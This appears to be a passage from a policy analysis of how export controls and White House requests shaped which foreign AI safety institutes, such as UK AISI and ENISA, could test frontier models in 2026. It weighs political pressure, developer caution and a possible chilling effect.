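| All foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce's license requirement | Political hostility to Anthropic |
| UK AISI from Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic withheld the model | US pressure, or caution after the July incident |
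| ENISA from Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic limited it to US organizations | US pressure |
| UK AISI from models released in late September | White House request | Fear of a new export order |

Pressure from Washington began before September. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organizations could use the latest models, a decision developers had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of that report, cites two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The report makes pressure over Mythos 5.1 more plausible, but UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 that month, so any such pressure had not yet ended its access.

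The White House said it made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is a weak reason to exclude UK AISI from Mythos 5.1. A model that is good at finding flaws in common software does endanger unpatched systems, and each additional organization with access could leak it. But Anthropic already let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though it blocked riskier cyber work. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, has also said that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

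Anthropic may have had security concerns of its own. After the July incident, it paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring. Anthropic had not finished reviewing UK AISI's transcripts when Mythos 5.1 came out. This could explain a delay in giving the institute a more capable model, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The institute kept working with Mythos 5 after the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes further experiments in simulated copies of the original test.

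Developers can also leave an evaluator out because British law does not require them to take part. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that depends on developers volunteering "has no teeth" and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, expects more exclusions because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. In his view, US officials may see a British-led network that depends on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He may be right about some officials, but he gives no evidence of their motives.

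### The chilling-effect argument

Export controls might have a chilling effect, with developers refusing lawful tests because they worry that Commerce will object and send another letter. Jones reports that the June order prompted fears of losing access to the most advanced models without warning.

A developer has reason to be cautious about sharing a model, since it gains little commercially from an extra outside test and could lose a great deal in another shutdown. If sharing the model raised the chance of a second 18-day shutdown by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 0.18 days, or about four hours, of worldwide service. That loss may outweigh the value of a voluntary test to the company.

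Officials have encouraged these fears. In October 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports Michael's claim that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model. Anthropic's side disputes parts of this account, but other developers will have understood it as a warning.

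Michael was talking about companies that do not cooperate with the government, and he did not say that giving a model to UK AISI would count as failing to cooperate. He also mentioned other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department, so developers would have reason to stay on good terms with the administration even if it had no power over exports.

Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards in July, and OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release. This is also evidence against the idea that the June order scared developers away from foreign evaluators in general, since they should have been most cautious in the weeks after it. The timing fits better with a narrower claim, that developers share models with allies until the White House asks them not to, and then comply partly because they remember the order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's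 request in June, two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic.

It is hard to prove that fear of an export order has led developers to turn away foreign evaluators. No company has publicly given that reason, and developers' desire for government contracts and influence over policy could also explain their decisions.

### How serious a barrier is export law?

The June order, which cut off even close allies, supports the view that export law is a serious barrier. Commerce could send a similar letter at any time, and that possibility gives the government's informal requests more weight.

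Export law could also have effects that go unreported. A developer's lawyers might advise against sending a detailed cyber transcript to Japan, or an institute in Kenya might not ask for access because it expects a refusal. The known cases cannot show how often this happens. It is more likely with transcripts and expert notes than with hosted access, because some transcripts and notes do need a license or an exception.

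The argument that export law is a secondary cause of evaluators' lack of access relies on events in the months without an order. In April, Anthropic gave UK AISI more access than it gave Japan's institute, although the rules treated the two countries alike. In September, OpenAI shared its model but Anthropic did not. The White House then cut off access through a request and restored it after British lobbying. UK AISI had also resumed testing new Anthropic models before BIS removed the control on model weights in November.

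These facts suggest that export law is a secondary barrier rather than the main one. The law fully explains the loss of access in June and may help explain why developers obeyed the White House in September. It does not explain why Anthropic chose only one foreign government tester in April or why ENISA waited so long after the order ended.

An exemption for allied evaluators that also applied to private letters would have protected UK AISI in June, if Anthropic had been willing and able to keep the models running for it. In September, the exemption would have removed the threat of an export order over sharing a model with the institute, but the White House could still have asked Anthropic and OpenAI to wait, and they could have agreed.
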